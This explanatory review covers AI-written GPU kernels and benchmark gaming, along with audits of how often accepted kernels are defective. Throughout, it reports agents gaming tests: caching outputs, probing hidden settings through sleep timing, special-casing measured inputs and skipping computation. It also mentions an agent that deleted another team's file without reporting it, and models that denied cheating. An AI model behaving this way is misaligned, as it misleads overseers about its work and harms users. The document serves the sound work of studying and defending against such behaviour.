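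Other verdicts are more debatable. GPT-5 sped up NumPy's exponential function for 16-bit numbers by storing the answers to all 65,536 possible inputs in a table. The developers present this as a hack because it speeds up only the case that some tests use and replaces one of NumPy's built-in functions. Yet the table is correct for every 16-bit input. The developers acknowledge that the line between a hack and a legitimate optimisation can be surprisingly ambiguous, so the 30% figure depends partly on their criteria.

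*Agentic Kernel Optimization* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a clearer case. Its agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, optimised a mixture-of-experts layer, the part of some language models that sends each token to a few specialised sub-networks. The agents could edit only the kernel, not the benchmark, but some early runs still had measured speedups above 1,000x. The benchmark repeatedly called the kernel with the same inputs at the same memory address, so an agent made the kernel store its output under that address. Only the first call computed the output. Later calls returned the stored copy, which was correct because the inputs had not changed. In real use, new data can arrive at an old address, and the kernel could then return the output for the previous data.

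Luo and colleagues responded by adding a rule against such caching to every agent's instructions. The final kernel for this layer was 93 times as fast as PyTorch. Another kernel from the project reached a 1,101x speedup, for a believable reason. It picks the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens in a sequence. If the sequence has no more than 2,048 tokens, all of them qualify, so the kernel can skip the scoring that the PyTorch reference still performs. This was true of 69 of the 128 test workloads. A huge speedup is a good reason to inspect the code, but it doesn't prove that anything is wrong. Nobody on the team reviewed the kernel code, so confidence in the results depends on the benchmark and the agents' instructions.

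*HPCAgent-Bench* (Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues, 2026) measured how much caching can distort a score. One program scored 5,309x when the inputs stayed the same and 20x on new inputs. The improvement was real, but the score on repeated inputs exaggerated it by a factor of about 265.

The benchmark normally uses one secret set of inputs for practice scores and another for the final grade. Agents looked for ways around this too. One agent, whose only feedback was a speedup, submitted code that slept for a time that depended on a hidden setting, to try to work out the setting from the reported speedup. It gained nothing because the final grade used different inputs. In another task, agents could read the program that generated the practice inputs, which always put the target item in the same part of the data. Twelve final answers searched that part first and would have missed an earlier match.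 The hidden generator included earlier matches, so the benchmark rejected all twelve.

Automatic checks flagged 54 of 10,633 graded submissions for inspection. The checks look only for impossible speeds and certain suspicious features of the code or its use of the hardware, so these figures do not measure the share of submissions that exploited the tests.

### Gallego's experiment

In these cases, an agent found a hole in a particular benchmark. Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, shows that a simple search can produce similar results even when nobody asks the model to cheat and the final test has no obvious hole. He used two suites of kernels for Apple's graphics chips, with ten tasks from scientific computing and twelve from cryptography. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. Each search ran for 10 to 15 rounds:

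1. The model receives the task, the best kernel so far and the latest test results.
2. It writes a new kernel.
3. The harness runs the kernel on a few settings, usually three, such as three input sizes. The score is the geometric mean of the fractions of the hardware's maximum speed that it reaches, or 0 if any output is wrong.
4. The new kernel replaces the old one only if it scores higher.

After the last round, Gallego measured the winning code once on a held-out setting, such as a different size, a different prime for the arithmetic or data with a different distribution. The cryptographic task descriptions explicitly required the code to work for general settings.

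Of 65 completed searches, 53 ended with a kernel at least 5% faster than the starting kernel on the measured settings. Sixteen of these wins (30%) didn't transfer, meaning the kernel was less than 5% faster than the starting one on the held-out setting, or gave wrong answers. The 95% confidence interval is about 20% to 44%, assuming the wins are independent.

Gallego identified four ways in which kernels exploited or overfitted the measured settings, and also found two harmless failures.

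| What happened | Cases | Example | Speedup on measured settings | Speedup on held-out setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned only the measured case | 9 | Sumcheck, Opus 4.7 | 8.14x | 0.90x |
| Unmeasured case gives wrong answers | 2 | Lookup, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.5x | wrong |
| Strategy fits only the measured data | 3 | Bucket sorting, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.87x | 1.02x |
| No room for improvement | 2 | Number transform, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.40x | 1.01x |
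| Description revealed the held-out setting | 4, counted as transfers | Kyber, GPT-5.5 | 3.92x | 4.08x |

The sumcheck task, a step in some cryptographic proofs, multiplies several tables of numbers together. All the measured settings had two tables. Opus 4.7 wrote a kernel with a very fast path for two tables and a slow general path for any other number, and in its notes it called two "the benchmark case". The held-out setting had three tables and a different prime, so the kernel took the slow path and ran 10% slower than the starting code. The task description prohibited fixing the number of tables at compile time, so the kernel read the number at run time and then checked whether it was two.

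Someone who only ever needs two tables with the measured prime would get the 8.14x speedup. The failure matters to anyone who believed the description and expected the kernel to be fast in general. Eight of the nine kernels in this group were correct on the held-out setting but slower than the original, so those eight would have passed a hidden test that checked only correctness.

Reading the code would not always reveal the problem. In another task, Opus 4.7 rewrote a multiplication routine to use small tables that each thread stores in its registers, the chip's fastest memory. In the measured settings, each thread used the routine three times, and the code ran 2.10 times as fast. In the held-out setting, each thread used it fifteen times, the registers overflowed, and the code ran 0.34 times as fast. The code had no branch for the measured settings, and the held-out setting did not appear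 in the model's reasoning.

The 36.5x kernel used modular arithmetic, in which results wrap around at a prime number, and had separate code for each of two primes. The search used only one of them. In the code for the other, a constant of about nine billion was too large by 5, so the kernel gave wrong answers on the held-out setting. GPT-5.5 wrote the right constant for the same task, and its kernel was 46 times as fast on the measured settings and 27 times as fast on the held-out one.

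Opus 4.7 wrote the other wrong kernel, which had versions for 8, 16 and 32 dimensions and sent every other size to the 32-dimension version. It failed on the held-out problem, which had 24 dimensions.

The measured data spread evenly over the buckets, and the models produced bucket-sorting kernels that work well for even data. The kernels contain no rule aimed at the test, but they lost nearly all of their speedup on the held-out data. A single bucket received about 38% of the traffic there, and the threads responsible for it had to work through a long queue.

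The two harmless cases had almost no room for a speedup in the held-out setting. One starting kernel already ran at 97% of the hardware's limit in that setting, so no new kernel could beat it by 5%.

The other 37 wins (70%) did transfer. Opus 4.7's kernel for one elliptic-curve task was 2.70 times as fast on the measured curve and 2.71 times as fast on a different one, because it read everything about the curve from its inputs. But four of the 37 winning kernels were written for a held-out setting that the task description had revealed. Counting these four as failures, and no longer counting the two harmless cases, would raise the failure rate from 30% to 34%. Excluding the harmless cases from the failures without adding the four would lower it to 26%.

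The study is small, with one type of chip and only one search for most combinations of task and model. When Gallego repeated three of the searches, the sumcheck kernel again failed on the held-out setting, at 0.89x, but for a different reason. Another search produced no win the second time. An AI model sorted the failures into groups, and a second model, without access to the first one's answers, chose the same group in 15 of 21 cases. Their answers on whether a kernel had gamed the test at all matched in 18 of 21.

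### What happened when the held-out setting was secret

Three of the cryptographic task descriptions accidentally mentioned the held-out setting. Gallego used this mistake for an experiment, running each of the three tasks twice with each of the three models, once with the original description and once with that mention removed.

The original descriptions disclosed the held-out setting, and four of the nine winning kernels had special code for it as a result. None of these special cases appeared once the setting was removed from the descriptions. One kernel in the second round of searches still had code for the held-out size, but the model had tuned that kernel for every size it supported. The size is also part of a published standard, and hiding a setting does little good if a model can guess it.

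The results for speed are less clear. On the Kyber task, GPT-5.5's kernel fell from 2.31x to 0.68x on the held-out setting once the task description no longer disclosed that setting. Gallego takes this as evidence that the leak had hidden a failure. But on the same task, Opus 4.7 improved from wrong answers to 2.29x without the leak, and Gemini 3.1 Pro improved from 0.54x to 2.17x. Overall, seven of nine kernels passed with the leak and eight of nine without it. Each condition had only one search, so GPT-5.5's drop could be due to chance. The experiment is good evidence that models write code for settings disclosed to them, but it doesn't establish how much this inflates the results.

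### How much a score can rise without real improvement

Gallego also proves limits on how far a search can mislead its own test. Suppose a test uses *N* settings drawn at random from those that users will run, and the search receives *k* yes-or-no answers about its candidates. Let *B* be the distance between the lowest and highest possible scores. With probability 1 − β, the winner's measured score exceeds its true average by no more than

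*r* = *B* × √( ((*k* + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / (2*N*) )

There are only 2ᵏ possible sequences of *k* yes-or-no answers, so the search can reach at most about 2ᵏ⁺¹ different kernels, whatever its strategy. For any single kernel fixed in advance, the chance of a large overestimate shrinks exponentially as *N* grows. Adding these chances for all the reachable kernels gives the bound.

In practice, a useful bound requires many test settings. With three settings, ten rounds that each reveal only whether the new kernel beat the old one, and 95% confidence, *r* is 1.33 times the whole range of scores, so the test guarantees nothing. Guaranteeing the score to within a tenth of the range would take about 530 settings. Gallego's harness reported exact speeds, which carry much more information than a yes or no, so it would need about 67,000. The guarantee also assumes random settings, while benchmark designers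 normally choose a few by hand.

A second result shows that a search can achieve inflation of this order if programs can recognise a setting and run faster or slower accordingly. Suppose a test contains 48 settings drawn at random from 12 equally common types. By chance, some types appear in the test more often than others. The search groups the types into six pairs. For each pair, it compares a neutral kernel with one that is fast on one type and slow on the other. The comparison shows which type is more common in the test. The final kernel is fast on the more common type in each pair and slow on the other.

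Users gain nothing on average, because they meet all twelve types equally often. Yet if the speed differences are as large as the theory allows, the measured score rises by at least 3 points out of 100 on average. In simulations it rises by about 14. This proves that inflation is possible with very little feedback. Gallego sometimes writes as if every search will produce it, which the result doesn't prove.

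The theory also supports a practical defence: draw the held-out setting from a very large range of values, so that a kernel with special code for a few of them will almost certainly not cover the one chosen. For example, a test could pick a size at random from 100,000 values instead of using one of the few primes in published standards. Two of Gallego's held-out sizes, 192 and 1,536, exposed kernels that the models had specialised for powers of two. But a large range doesn't protect against a strategy that suits a whole class of data, like the one for evenly filled buckets. Catching such a strategy requires measuring speed on data with a different distribution.

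### Will better models stop doing this?

Some kinds of cheating will probably become rarer. In the Kevin experiments, a more capable model no longer had to copy the reference to earn a reward. Developers can also train models to respect the purpose of a task, and differences between current models suggest that these training choices matter.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measured how often 20 models cheated on ordinary agent tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8% of runs. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. Gemini 3.8 Flash, also from Google, had the highest rate, 62.8%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an example from the test in which an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file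 that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

Earlier results were worse. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models tested by the UK's AI Security Institute cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most denied it when asked. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found that strict instructions reduced cheating on such tasks from 33.0% to 8.5% across 22 models. Under the strictest instructions, eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. Four models cheated more when told not to. Instructions like those Luo and colleagues gave their agents are therefore worth including, but they can't replace a better test.

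Gray Swan's figures are useful for choosing a model, but they don't predict how often a model's kernels will exploit a benchmark. The scenarios mostly test whether an agent respects the limits and purpose of a job. The figures also count each run equally, whereas a kernel search writes many candidates and keeps the one with the best score. Suppose, as an illustration, that a model cheats on 0.8% of its kernels and that the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one cheat among 100 candidates is 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or 55%. At a cheating rate of 4.1%, it is over 98%. If a cheat gets past the checks and looks fastest, the search will keep it.

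Much of what Gallego found also isn't the kind of cheating that Gray Swan measures. Opus 4.7 openly described its special path for two tables, and choosing a method that suits evenly distributed data doesn't break any rules. Even an honest model could make both choices if the feedback rewarded them.

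## How often does accepted low-level code hide defects?

In *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Shah and Shrestha (2026) present the largest audit of how much code that passes its tests is defective. They re-examined 2,638 AI-written Triton kernels already accepted by the system that produced them. They report that 62.1% fail at least one of their stricter checks, and that 39.5% have a fault that doesn't depend on any choice of tolerance. Both figures depend heavily on whether a kernel has to preserve NaNs and infinities. Sarkar planted the errors in his kernels and Gallego studied speedups, so neither measured how often accepted code is defective.

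### Where the kernels came from

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. Kernel*, trained a fairly small model to write kernels using examples from OpenAI's GPT-5, which wrote Triton replacements for PyTorch modules in five rounds. After each round, their test environment, KernelGYM, ran the code and returned error messages if it failed or timing data if it worked. The public release contains 8,920 of these five-round sequences, each ending in a finished kernel.

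Shah and Shrestha selected their sample in four steps:

1. They kept seven kinds of operation, including matrix multiplication, softmax, convolution and sums. This left 3,134 kernels.
2. They dropped 164 kernels that had no recorded speedup.
3. They dropped 51 whose PyTorch version takes no floating-point input, because the checks work by changing such inputs.
4. They dropped 281 that failed because of the compiler or the test sandbox, which left 2,638.

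The release doesn't include labels for which kernels were correct, so in the second step a kernel counts as accepted if it has a recorded speedup. This is reasonable because KernelGYM measures speed only for kernels whose outputs match the reference on its test inputs. The first step leaves out simple operations such as adding two lists, so the results don't describe the whole collection.

### The twelve checks

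The checks follow a classification of kernel errors in *Kernel Contracts* (Veit, 2026). The correct outputs come from the original PyTorch module, run in fp32. Each percentage below is out of the kernels to which that check applied.

| Group | What the kernel has to do | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Values | Match PyTorch on random numbers, zeros, and very large and very small numbers | 23.6% |
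| Values | Keep rounding errors in sums within a calculated limit | 13.7% |
| Values | Handle an input that exposes a bad order of addition | 5.3% |
| Values | Compute correct gradients, which training needs | not applicable |
| Shapes | Work for other batch sizes, lengths and widths | 18.1% |
| Determinism | Give the same output, bit for bit, five times | 4.9% |
| Precision | Give correct results in fp32, fp16 and bf16 | 11.3% |
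| Precision | Keep running totals in fp32 when the inputs are fp16 | 13.8% |
| Special values | Return NaNs and infinities where PyTorch does | 34.2% |
| Special values | Treat numbers extremely close to zero as PyTorch does | 9.3% |
| Resources | Leave the output on the same device as the input | 1.8% |
| Resources | Stay within the chip's limits on registers and memory | not applicable |

Several of these checks need a tolerance, which Shah and Shrestha derive from the way rounding errors build up. The tolerance for a sum grows with the square root of the number of values, so adding a hundred times as many numbers makes it ten times as wide. To test the thresholds, they added errors of known size to correct results. For the main value check, a correct kernel was off by about 0.0000003 and a wrong one by at least 0.0024. The threshold, about 0.00004, differs from both by a factor of more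 than 50. The check for a bad order of addition has much less room, with a threshold only 1.2 times below the smallest real error.

### What the headline figures count

In total, 1,639 kernels (62.1%) failed at least one check or didn't run, and 1,043 (39.5%) had at least one of five problems that count as faults at any tolerance.

| Fault | Kernels |
|---|---|
| Returns an ordinary number where PyTorch returns NaN or infinity | 868 |
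| Gives different outputs on repeated runs | 126 |
| Doesn't run | 62 |
| Returns the same piece of memory on every call | 25 |
| Causes a GPU error during the checks | 16 |

Without the check for NaNs and infinities, the share of accepted kernels that are broken at any tolerance falls from 39.5% to 8.7%, or 229 kernels, and the 62.1% figure falls to 42.9%. Most of the kernels in the 39.5% therefore count as broken only because of that check.

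Most people would call nearly everything in the remaining 8.7% a defect. One matrix-multiplication kernel, for example, returned its result in the same memory each time, so a second run overwrites the first result even if the caller has kept it. Shah and Shrestha attribute its recorded 4.04x speedup to this shortcut. Some cases in this group are debatable. Some of the 62 kernels that didn't run may have failed because of the software versions on the test machine. A kernel whose threads add to a shared total in whatever order they finish can give results that differ in the last digits from run to run, which many users accept.

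The 42.9% is harder to interpret because it mixes faults that matter to different users. One kernel for RMSNorm, an operation that rescales a row of numbers, returned NaN when its inputs were around a million. This is a real fault, but a model whose values stay small would never trigger it. Other kernels work only for the shape they were written for, which is a legitimate choice if users know about it. The figure is best read as the share of kernels that can't replace the PyTorch module in every situation, even if NaNs and infinities don't matter.

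The audit also gives a rough estimate of how often kernels fail at the original shape with ordinary inputs. Shah and Shrestha reran KernelBench's standard test on all 2,638 kernels. At the original tolerance of 0.01, 6.3% failed, although KernelGYM had accepted them. At the newer tolerance of 0.0001 for fp32, 15.4% failed. Differences in hardware and software may explain some of these failures, and the test can miss defects like those in the softmax examples.

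### Is a swallowed NaN a defect?

A kernel can lose a NaN even if no instruction explicitly removes it. For example, a kernel might compute ReLU by returning *x* if *x* is greater than 0 and returning 0 otherwise. A greater-than comparison with NaN is always false, so this kernel returns 0 for NaN, whereas PyTorch's ReLU returns NaN. A search for the largest number in a row can skip NaNs for the same reason. This may help explain why faults that involve no tolerance were most common in reductions, the group that includes sums and maximums, at 59.1% compared with 26.2% for softmax.

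Engineers commonly treat a NaN loss as a warning and stop the training run, and software for fp16 training often skips an update if a gradient has overflowed. When Shah and Shrestha were training a 1.1-billion-parameter model, a NaN appeared near step 250, which led them to find and fix the cause. A factor that should have shrunk the model's internal state had drifted above 1, so the state grew until it overflowed. If a kernel had hidden the NaN, training could have continued with corrupted numbers.

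There are also good reasons not to count this as a defect. Shah and Shrestha acknowledge that the kernel's author may never have intended to support inputs with scattered NaNs and infinities. A service that runs a finished model on finite, well-scaled inputs should rarely produce such values. Compilers have long offered a similar trade-off, such as GCC's fast-math option, which lets the compiler assume that NaNs and infinities never occur. The diagonal-matrix kernel also showed that the reference's NaN isn't always the better answer.

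Shah and Shrestha reply that each kernel is meant to be a drop-in replacement for one PyTorch module, so a change in behaviour is a violation even if somebody might prefer it. But they left out the check on numbers extremely close to zero, because production kernels often round these to zero on purpose. Including it would have raised the figure from 39.5% to 43.7%.

Which defect rate applies depends on how the kernel will be used. If it will be used for training, a swallowed NaN should count as a defect, and the rate is 39.5%. For a kernel that only ever receives finite inputs and can't overflow, swallowing NaNs is an undocumented restriction, and 8.7% is closer to the true rate.

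### Do the checks reject good kernels?

A high failure rate could also mean that the checks are too strict. To test this, Shah and Shrestha ran seven of their own kernels through the ten checks they had used on GPT-5's kernels, and all seven passed. This is only weak evidence that the checks aren't too strict. They had used six of the seven kernels to set the tolerances, so only one tested the tolerances independently. Seven passes alone are also too few to rule out that the checks reject 35% of good kernels, by the formula for a run of passes.

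The control is weakest for the shape check, which applied to only one of the seven kernels. The check had originally rejected another kernel, which didn't verify that two of its inputs had matching sizes. Shah and Shrestha added the missing guard to both that kernel and its reference, after which the check no longer applied to it. They had found a real bug, but they had very little evidence that correct kernels pass the shape check.

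They also compared their copy of KernelBench's test with the benchmark's own code on 1,030 kernels, and the verdicts agreed in 98.5% of cases. This shows that they copied the lenient test faithfully, but it doesn't help determine whether the stricter test is right.

Of the 2,638 kernels, 1,487 passed the standard test and failed the new checks, while only 14 did the reverse. If a test only adds requirements, every kernel it accepts also passes the more lenient test, so all the disagreements go one way. Shah and Shrestha are therefore mistaken when they argue that a merely stricter test would disagree with the lenient one in both directions. A lopsided split is expected whether or not the added requirements are reasonable.

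The hand audit is better evidence. Shah and Shrestha examined 31 kernels on which the two tests disagreed:

- Sixteen were broken. Eleven of these had a fault that involves no tolerance, and two more produced a NaN from finite inputs.
- Eight had real numerical errors, but whether they were acceptable depended on the tolerance.
- Seven were out of scope and shouldn't have counted. One of them took no floating-point input at all, yet had a recorded speedup of 36x.

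About half of the 31 disputed cases were clearly defective, and almost a quarter were not valid. These shares can't be applied to all 1,487 disagreements, because Shah and Shrestha chose the 31 to cover every kind of fault and judged the cases themselves.

Errors that depend on the tolerance can be hard to judge. Martínez and Sorensen (2026), in *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels*, gave KernelBench a simple textbook matrix multiplication as the solution to its matrix-vector task. The code was correct, but the benchmark rejected it because rounding made its result differ from PyTorch's by up to 53.5. But small errors can do harm in a complete model. *ForgeMegakernel* (2026) reports that generated kernels accepted on their final output alone lowered three language models' scores on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, by 1.0 to 2.5 points.

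### Other audits of AI-written kernels

Shah and Shrestha also checked native CUDA kernels from Sakana AI's archive, and the results support a milder conclusion. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) describes the archive as about 30,000 kernels generated with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Shah and Shrestha took the first 214 suitable kernels that the archive lists as correct. One timed out, and the other 213 all failed a precision check because they support only fp32, so the researchers set the precision results aside. Of the 213, 43 (20.2%) failed at least one other check. 37 couldn't handle a new shape, nine treated numbers near zero differently, and four gave varying outputs. Only one failed the main value check.

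These kernels were therefore inflexible, but they almost always gave the right values at the shape they were written for. The sample isn't random, and because the archive averages more than a hundred kernels per task, the first 214 may cover only a few tasks.

*KernelAudit* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested another 229 kernels from the archive and found wrong outputs in 35 (15%). Its sample, unlike Shah and Shrestha's, included kernels that some of the usual tests reject, which may explain part of the difference. The full study covers 716 cases from seven collections and checks separately whether a kernel gives wrong outputs, calls a library for work it should do itself, or distorts its timing.

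Li and colleagues examined the kernels that each of six existing acceptance tests had accepted from the two main collections of AI-written CUDA kernels. Depending on the test, they judged between 56.1% and 70.8% of the accepted kernels to be in violation, but found evidence of wrong outputs in only 4.0% to 10.1%. Most of the other kernels in violation called a library such as NVIDIA's, which the study forbade but the original prompts had not generally ruled out. For KernelGYM's test, which had accepted Shah and Shrestha's sample, the share with wrong outputs was 9.1%.

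Li and colleagues' audit was also stricter than human reviewers. Two people examined 120 cases without seeing the audit's verdicts, and a third settled their disagreements. After weighting, the audit caught 96% of the kernels the reviewers considered defective, but it also failed 37% of those they considered clean. Some of the gap arose because the reviewers allowed library calls that a kernel openly declared. By the reviewers' standard, 44% to 52% of the accepted kernels were in violation.

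One of the wrong kernels, from a different collection, shows why a test should call the code more than once. The kernel was supposed to compute the square root of an exponential. Its first call was correct, but on the second and third calls, 75% of the outputs were outside the tolerance.

*Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (Fountoulakis, Melnichenko and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of the five fastest entries in each of four public linear-algebra kernel competitions held by the GPU MODE community. All 20 entries had passed the scored tests, but 18 failed at least once on new inputs. One of those 18 then passed every rerun, and nobody has explained why.

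Their most detailed results are for a competition in QR factorisation, which splits a matrix into two factors that are easier to compute with. The researchers kept the organisers' input generator, accuracy requirements and GPU model, and ran 1,050 test cases:

| Entry | Failed cases |
|---|---|
| 1st place, 107 times as fast as the baseline | 155 |
| 2nd place | 46 |
| 3rd place | 327 |
| 4th place | 3 |
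| 5th place | 357 |
| Baseline, which uses NVIDIA's own routine | 0 |

Four of the five entries contained code that recognises matrices from the competition's generator. One checks four matrices in a batch of order-1,024 matrices, and if they look like the generator's nearly redundant kind, it processes only 768 of the 1,024 columns. The fourth-placed entry used a standard routine for inputs that its fast methods didn't cover, and all three failures came from the fast methods.

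This is strong evidence that winning a speed contest is a poor indicator of reliability, even on inputs from the same generator. It is weaker evidence about AI in particular, because nobody has documented who or what wrote each entry. The organisers invited people to enter with their AI agents, and some participants described doing so. The fastest entries are also more likely than typical kernels to have given up reliability for speed.

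### Is human-written code any better?

NVIDIA's routine provides a rough human-written comparison for the QR competition, and it passed every case. But a mature library routine is a demanding standard, and even such routines sometimes fail. In the eigenvalue competition, NVIDIA's routine failed the organisers' checker on 38 inputs and stopped with an error on two more.

Li and colleagues' 89 Triton kernels from production software, presumably written mostly by people, are closer to an ordinary comparison group. Fourteen of them (16%) gave wrong outputs. The rates for the AI-written collections were similar, at 10%, 15% and 17%. In another group of eight handwritten kernels, one failed.

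These results don't show that people and AI models are equally reliable. The groups performed different tasks, and the audit reached no overall verdict on 32 of the 89 production kernels. It also relied on references written by Li and colleagues. When they instead used the original projects' references for 26 cases, 16 failed, which may reflect problems in those references more than defects in the kernels. A fair test would give people and models the same tasks and apply the same checks to their code.

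The table lists the main rates and the earlier result from *KernelMutate*, all for GPU kernels. These results can't be applied to AI-written C, C++, assembly or unsafe Rust, where programs usually branch more and many defects are memory errors that comparing numerical outputs would miss.

| Audit | Sample | What counts as a defect | Rate | What it can't be generalised to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and Shrestha | 2,638 accepted Triton kernels by GPT-5 | Fails any check or doesn't run | 62.1%; 42.9% without the NaN and infinity check | Newer models; use with one shape and ordinary inputs |
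| Shah and Shrestha | The same kernels | A fault that involves no tolerance | 39.5%; 8.7% without the NaN and infinity check | Newer models; simple operations such as adding lists |
| Shah and Shrestha | 213 CUDA kernels from Sakana AI's archive | Fails any check except precision | 20.2% | The rest of the archive, since the sample wasn't random |
| Li and colleagues | AI-written CUDA kernels accepted by one of six tests | Wrong outputs | 4.0% to 10.1% | Kernels that the audit couldn't decide on |
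| Li and colleagues | The same kernels | Wrong outputs or forbidden library calls | 56.1% to 70.8% | Tasks that allow library calls |
| Li and colleagues | 89 production Triton kernels | Wrong outputs | 16% | Human-written code in general |
| *KernelMutate* | 838 published AI-written CUDA kernels | Fails at least one varied or extreme input | 37% | Use within the limits a publisher intended |
| Fountoulakis and colleagues | 20 top competition entries, partly AI-written | Fails at least one new input | 90% | Kernels that nobody selected for extreme speed |

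## How much of the speed survives stricter checking?

Some of the fastest kernels in a benchmark are faulty, and accepting them overstates how much speed AI-written code delivers. A slow baseline also overstates it, even when every kernel is correct. *KernelBench-Verified*, published in July 2026 by researchers at Meta and Stanford, corrects both problems in KernelBench. With these corrections, the average speed of kernels written by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the best of the seven models tested, fell from 1.43 times PyTorch's speed to 0.88 times.

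The other six models, from Anthropic, Google and Moonshot AI, averaged between 0.47x and 0.80x under the corrected test. Each model wrote five kernels per task from a single prompt, without feedback, and only the fastest correct one counted. Stronger models have appeared since the researchers ran the tests in May 2026, so the results are a better guide to how much the test matters than to what models can do today.

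### The baseline and the hidden tests

The new baseline uses TF32, a mode in which NVIDIA's chips multiply fp32 matrices on Tensor Cores, which are circuits built for fast matrix multiplication. TF32 keeps the range of fp32 but rounds the inputs to about the precision of fp16. It can make matrix multiplication up to eight times as fast, and a PyTorch user can switch it on with one line of code. KernelBench leaves it off, so a model's code can show a large speedup just by calling NVIDIA's library with TF32 on.

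The hidden tests run each kernel on the original inputs and on those inputs multiplied separately by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. A kernel that fails on any of them counts as wrong. The input shapes stay the same because the researchers consider it legitimate to tune a kernel for one shape.

The table separates the two effects for GPT-5.5.

| Tasks | Original speedup | Drop from hidden tests | Drop from TF32 baseline | Corrected speedup |
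|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations | 1.37x | 15% | 23% | 0.90x |
| Short sequences of operations | 1.67x | 3% | 47% | 0.85x |

The new baseline accounts for most of the drop in speedup, especially on sequences of operations, where matrix multiplication and convolution take up much of the time. The hidden tests matter more for single operations such as activation functions, which TF32 doesn't speed up and which offer the easiest shortcuts. Across all 250 tasks, the new baseline cut at least one model's speedup by half or more on 59, and the hidden tests exposed a wrong kernel on 35. Six tasks are in both groups, and 162 are in neither.

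GPT-5.5's kernels beat PyTorch on 53% of all tasks and 65% of the sequences, but a minority of large slowdowns lowered the average to 0.88x. In one task, which has a matrix multiplication followed by four short steps, GPT-5.5 fused the short steps into one kernel, and the result ran at 0.21x PyTorch's speed.

The researchers say fusion saved too little time to matter next to the multiplication. But they estimate that PyTorch needs about 0.95 milliseconds for this task, so a program at 0.21x takes about 4.5 milliseconds, and a negligible saving can't explain that slowdown. A likelier cause is that GPT-5.5's program multiplied in full fp32 while the baseline used TF32. The researchers acknowledge that their baseline penalises models that leave the multiplication to NVIDIA's library. If the difference in precision caused the slowdown, a user could recover some of the lost speed by switching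 on TF32 for the generated program too.

A second experiment in bf16 supports this reading, because bf16 uses Tensor Cores by default on both sides of the comparison. On the same task, GPT-5.5's bf16 kernel ran at 1.70x. Its average was 1.63x on sequences and 1.12x on complete models, but 0.90x on single operations. Fusion helps more in bf16 because the multiplication finishes sooner, so moving intermediate results takes a larger share of the total time. But GPT-5.5 also made more mistakes, and its success rate on sequences fell from 99% to 84.5%.

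The average speedup also depends on the tolerance, and a tighter tolerance can raise it because the average includes only correct kernels. At the tolerance of 0.001 that the researchers chose, GPT-5.5 solved 99% of the single operations and averaged 0.90x. At 0.0001, which KernelBench now uses for fp32, it solved 83% and averaged 1.25x, because the tighter tolerance removed many slow kernels that compute long sums. Combining the published averages for the three groups of tasks gives about 0.98x overall at the tighter tolerance, compared with 0.88x at 0.001. The fast_p measure avoids this problem because a wrong kernel always counts against the model.

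### Correct kernels that cost more

By this test's standard, writing a correct kernel is now much easier than writing a fast one. The seven models solved between 88% and 98% of all tasks. Gemini 3 Flash solved 99% of the sequences, but its kernels averaged a 0.65x speedup, which means they ran slower than the baseline. The test doesn't check other shapes or non-finite values, which caused many of the failures in the audit of 2,638 kernels.

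The researchers also measured peak memory, which KernelBench ignores. Of GPT-5.5's correct kernels, 28% used more than PyTorch. Its kernels used less memory on 82% of the single operations but on only 36% of the complete models. In one extreme case, Gemini 3 Flash stored rearranged copies of a network's weights to avoid rearranging them at run time. NVIDIA's library already handles this with almost no overhead, so the program used 1.81 times as much memory as PyTorch and ran at 0.26 times its speed. Using extra memory to gain speed can be worthwhile, but using too much can crash a service whose GPU memory is nearly full.

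### The ReLU kernel that returned its input

The highest speedup in the study, 374x, came from a kernel that skipped the computation. The task was to apply ReLU to a table of 4,096 by 393,216 numbers, all between 0 and 1. ReLU leaves such numbers unchanged. GPT-5.5's program returned any input of exactly this shape untouched and ran a real ReLU kernel on all others.

Testing this program on negative numbers at the original shape immediately revealed errors of up to 1.0. Testing more shapes would not have revealed the problem, because the program computes the right answer for all the others. A good test therefore has to vary the values at the benchmark's shape as well as try new shapes. The model's prompt had included the code that generates the test inputs, which specifies their shape and range.

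Three other tasks were themselves flawed, because their correct output is always zero and a model could score well by skipping the computation. One of them takes the largest number in each row, subtracts the mean of that single number and applies GELU. GPT-5.5 noticed the flaw in all three, returned zeros and achieved speedups of 34x, 71x and 235x. Its answers are correct for every finite input, so no hidden test could reject them. The researchers removed the three tasks because these speedups don't measure skill at writing kernels.

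### What two AI judges found

After both corrections, 453 kernels still passed and beat PyTorch. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 each read the code of all 453 and judged whether it computed the same function as the reference. They agreed on a violation in only six. The researchers cleared two of these, which had fixed the length of a loop to the size given in the task, and counted the other four as hacks.

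The most serious of the four came from Kimi K2.6. The task compares a table of 32,768 by 32,768 predictions with a list of targets, one per column, and returns the average loss. The kernel used the row's target instead. Because the test data are random and independent, the average over a billion entries is almost the same, and the kernel scored 8.3x. Scaling or negating the numbers doesn't expose the error, because they stay independent, but data with some structure would. For example, if every prediction equalled its column's target, the correct loss would be 0, but the kernel would return about 1.

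Another of the four is less clearly a hack. GPT-5.5's kernel multiplies the numbers in a row one after another and stops when the running product reaches zero. This gives the right result for all finite inputs, because a product that has reached zero stays there unless a NaN or an infinity follows. One judge was therefore wrong to object that the kernel would fail for numbers of 1 or more. Its 4.3x speedup is still misleading, because with numbers between 0 and 1 the product underflows to zero after about 150 of the 32,768 steps. The kernel would have no such advantage on data whose product never reaches zero.

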